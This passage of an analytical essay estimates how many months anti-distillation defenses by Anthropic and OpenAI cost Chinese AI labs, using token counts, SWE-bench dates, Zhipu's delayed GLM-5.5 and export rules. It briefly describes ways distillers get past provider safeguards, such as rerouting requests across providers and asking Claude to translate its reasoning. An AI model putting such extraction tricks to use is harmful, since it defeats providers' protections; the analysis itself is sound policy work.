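| Some providers block distillation well | 50% | 50% | 2.3 | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.7) |
| All providers block it well | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 (1.8 to 3.0) |
| All block it well and substitutes are poor | 90% | 10% | 1.2 | 4.2 (3.3 to 5.5) |

The first row seems to fit spring 2026, when, according to Anthropic, operators linked to Alibaba still used Claude on a huge scale despite a complete ban. The second fits late 2026 better, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both strengthened their defenses while other routes remain open. The second row gives 0.8 months if distillation is worth only a factor of two, and 2.1 months if it is worth a factor of six.

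Moving from the first row to the last multiplies the result by eight, while changing m from 2 to 6 multiplies it by about 2.6 and changing g from 26 to 7 by only 1.7. Knowing how many useful answers still get through and how well other models can replace them would therefore help much more than better estimates of how fast followers' compute grows.

Distillation improves some skills more than others, but the calculation treats the gains as equal. Restrictions could set a lab back six months in long coding tasks and not at all in mathematics, and the average would not show that difference.

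### What a 99% cut would leave

In the table, s refers to the benefit of distillation, which can fall by much less than the number of tokens does. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The 90 to 99% reduction that Anthropic reported in October would leave 1 to 10 billion. Distilling R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion, so a 90% cut would leave more than enough for that, while a 99% cut would leave about a quarter of the amount needed.

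A lab could also make up for a cut by collecting for longer. Suppose MiniMax needed two months to collect its 100 billion tokens. After a 90% cut, it would need only about 24 days to collect 4 billion. After a 99% cut, it would need eight months to collect the same amount, which would be a serious obstacle because a newer Claude would probably be out by then.

As Reuters quotes it, though, Anthropic's figure covers only reasoning tokens, while the 100 billion tokens include visible answers, which a lab may still receive. The R1 comparison has the opposite weakness. Its 4 billion tokens included full reasoning traces, and a lab would probably need more text to get the same benefit from answers alone.

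Some projects need very little data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A project of this size could still go ahead even if restrictions cut the number of answers a lab can collect by 99.9%. But a few thousand examples can teach a model only a narrow skill or a style of working. A lab that wants to keep up in every kind of software engineering needs far more.

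### Dating the loss in coding

Anthropic's experiment with reasoning traces provides a different check. The student model trained on Claude's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, according to 许, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The dates when leading models passed these scores show how much progress the difference represents.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 72.5% and 72.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9%. By this measure, a distiller that can get only summaries loses six months of progress in coding.

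The result depends heavily on which scores count. OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% for a preview of o3 in December 2024. If that model counts as having reached the lower mark, the difference grows to 11 months. In May 2025, Anthropic reported 80.2% for Sonnet 4 when the model made several attempts at each problem and picked the best. If that score counts, the difference almost disappears.

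SWE-bench Verified is also narrow and aging. All 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, almost half from one, the web framework Django. The correct fixes have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. Scores near the top rise slowly because the remaining problems are harder or flawed, so the last few points look like more months of progress than they would on a newer test.

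Even if the test were perfect, a real lab would not be delayed by the full six months. Anthropic compared two student models that learned from the same teacher, but a lab can also use reinforcement learning and examples from other models. If these recovered half of the loss, the delay would be about three months, and only in coding. That is longer than the one or two months estimated for a whole model, which is consistent with Claude having been hardest to replace in coding.

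### One late model and two causes

The most direct evidence of a delay is a Reuters story that The Business Times published on November 26, 2026. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the person said new American limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

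A slip from November to the end of December is one or two months at most, and the safeguards caused only part of it. This agrees with the calculation above but is weak support, because it comes from one anonymous person talking about one model. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a jump of that size could delay any lab. Zhipu didn't respond to Reuters.

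One late model also doesn't mean Zhipu as a whole fell equally far behind. It released GLM-5.4 that same month, and if the model is as good as Zhipu says, customers lost little by waiting.

The computing rule is a separate matter. American export law used to cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy, as long as they were in a foreign data center. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but by May the Senate hadn't passed the bill. The Commerce Department then acted on its own, and since November 19 companies have needed a licence to give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips located abroad.

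The rule could slow Moonshot. The company normally releases a major model every six months, and it expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. It hasn't lost all access yet, and its forecast doesn't cover losing access to Claude.

| Delay | Reported cause | Size |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5, from November to the end of 2026 | Partly safeguards against distillation | One or two months in total |
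| GLM-5.5, from the end of 2026 to early 2027 | Computing rule | Up to three months, perhaps more |
| Moonshot's future models | Loss of all overseas computing, if it happens | Six months or more added to each interval |

Delays at other labs also suggest that chips are a cause. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research attributes such delays to American chip controls. The three agencies didn't list Tencent among the companies that distilled American models, though it may have done so without anyone accusing it. If Tencent relied less on distillation than Zhipu did, chips may explain much of Zhipu's delay too.

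If Moonshot released one model a year instead of two, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to its lag. The lag would also keep growing if each model improved no more than before. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year, according to scaling01, or about 7 per release, while the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At 7 points a year, Moonshot would fall about six months further behind each year. Nothing in the evidence on distillation suggests an effect that large.

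### Other teachers and new attacks

The estimate of one or two months assumes that a lab can't move its requests to a provider with weaker defenses. The agencies say Chinese labs already spread their requests across several providers and routes, and their software automatically switches to another when one is blocked.

Suppose a lab gets 60% of its benefit from Claude and 40% from other closed models. If Anthropic blocks 95% of the benefit from Claude, s is 57%. If the lab can send half of the blocked requests to one of Anthropic's competitors and get equally good answers, s falls to 28.5% and the months withheld also fall by half.

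OpenAI closed one of these routes in November by tightening its defenses. But the agencies also say that Chinese labs distilled Gemini and Grok, and either model could become the new target if its defenses are weaker. If the best model a distiller can still reach is nearly as good as the best one overall, strong protection of other models withholds very little.

Conversations saved by resellers are another leak, which Martindale describes as elusive. Anthropic's limits on reasoning traces make these conversations less valuable, because a distiller can't use another account's encrypted traces, but Claude's finished programs remain just as useful.

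Distillers also keep looking for new ways to extract reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Each new trick may work for a while before the provider notices it, and even brief access can be enough, because the distiller keeps the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a lab can ask an expensive model a difficult question once, keep the answer and train its own model on it.

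For example, a defense might block 99% of distillation for five months and then fail for three weeks. If a rival lab collected 640,000 exchanges a day, the rate Anthropic attributed to the Alibaba-linked operators, it would get more than 13 million in those three weeks, about as many as in MiniMax's entire alleged campaign. The lab would have its data even though the defense had worked on nearly 90% of days. A provider's average success rate can therefore make the restrictions look more effective than they are.

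Followers can adapt without attacking anyone by hiring experts, buying data and improving their own judges. These replacements take time to build, so r probably starts low after a cutoff and rises over the following months. The delay may be longer than the table shows for a lab that loses Claude just before it finishes a model, and very short for a lab that has a year to prepare.

### One delay or a new one with each model

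Suppose a follower releases a model every June and December, then loses access to its best teacher. The loss might push the whole schedule back once, so that later models appear in July and January and the follower stays one month further behind for good. Or it might add a month to the time each model takes to make, and those delays would add up to four months after four models.

The formula describes the first version, in which losing distillation lowers the follower's effective compute once and the follower then grows as fast as before. The restrictions have to stay in place to have this effect, because new models bring new skills that a follower would like to copy. Anthropic reported that MiniMax quickly shifted its traffic to a new Claude model, which suggests that MiniMax valued the newest teacher more than the previous one. If Anthropic relaxed its defenses for one generation, the follower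 could regain most of the lost month.

The months of delay would accumulate only if the restrictions slowed the follower's rate of progress. Its weaker models might attract fewer customers, leaving it less money for chips, or produce worse training data for the next generation. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs use American models as tools for their own research. A lab that lost those tools would do its research a little more slowly, and the slowdown would grow as AI does a larger share of the work.

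There are also reasons to expect the delay to shrink. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, less of a model's ability comes from rivals' answers. Open models keep improving and can replace closed ones as teachers for more kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that copying a leader's abilities mainly helps a lab catch up and won't put it ahead, so a follower close to the frontier has less left to copy.

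A roughly constant delay seems more likely than one that grows over time, at least for large labs with several other sources of data. This would be hard to confirm from benchmarks. The uncertainty in scaling01's ECI estimate for Kimi K3 covered almost four months of progress, so a change of one or two months in the lag would not show up. Missed release dates and the labs' spending on data would be more informative.

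The number of months also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress were twice as fast, a follower that was equally far behind in ability would trail by half as many months, but each month would bring more progress.

### Delaying public release

A provider could avoid distillation altogether by keeping its best model to itself for a while. Epoch AI lists this as one way for leading labs to make distillation harder, along with offering the best models only to selected customers.

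Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. A distiller with a fake account therefore had to wait about three and a half months longer than Anthropic's staff to use either model. No classifier or account ban has been shown to delay distillers for that long.

The wait of three and a half months delays only the skills that a follower would have learned from the new teacher, and the follower can keep learning from older teachers in the meantime. If a third of its progress came from the newest closed models, the wait would set it back a little over one month overall. That is similar to the estimate for access restrictions in late 2026.

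But waiting is far more expensive for the provider than banning accounts or hiding reasoning, because it keeps the model from all honest customers instead of inconveniencing some of them. If a new model would earn a hypothetical $500 million a month, holding it back for three and a half months would postpone $1.75 billion in sales. And if only one company waits, distillers can use its competitors' latest models.

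Some people want AI companies to slow down to leave more time for safety research, but worry that China would catch up. mtslive suggests that this worry may be exaggerated. If Chinese progress depends on public American models, slower American releases would slow Chinese labs too, while American labs could keep improving their models internally and preserve their lead. mtslive calls the idea speculation. It would fail to the extent that Chinese labs can progress on their own, and the small estimated effect of access restrictions suggests that large labs can do so in most areas.

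tilmanr and Schaeffer are interested in the same scenario, in which American companies agree to slow down but China doesn't. They pick out distillation among the things Chinese labs get from the United States because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix. Restrictions and delays would work together in that case. A delay protects a model until its release, and restrictions protect it afterwards.

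Delaying a model's release can keep its new abilities from followers, but it can also make the measured lag shorter than the real one. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July 2026 partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their most capable models, and that nobody would have spoken of catching up if GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had already been out.
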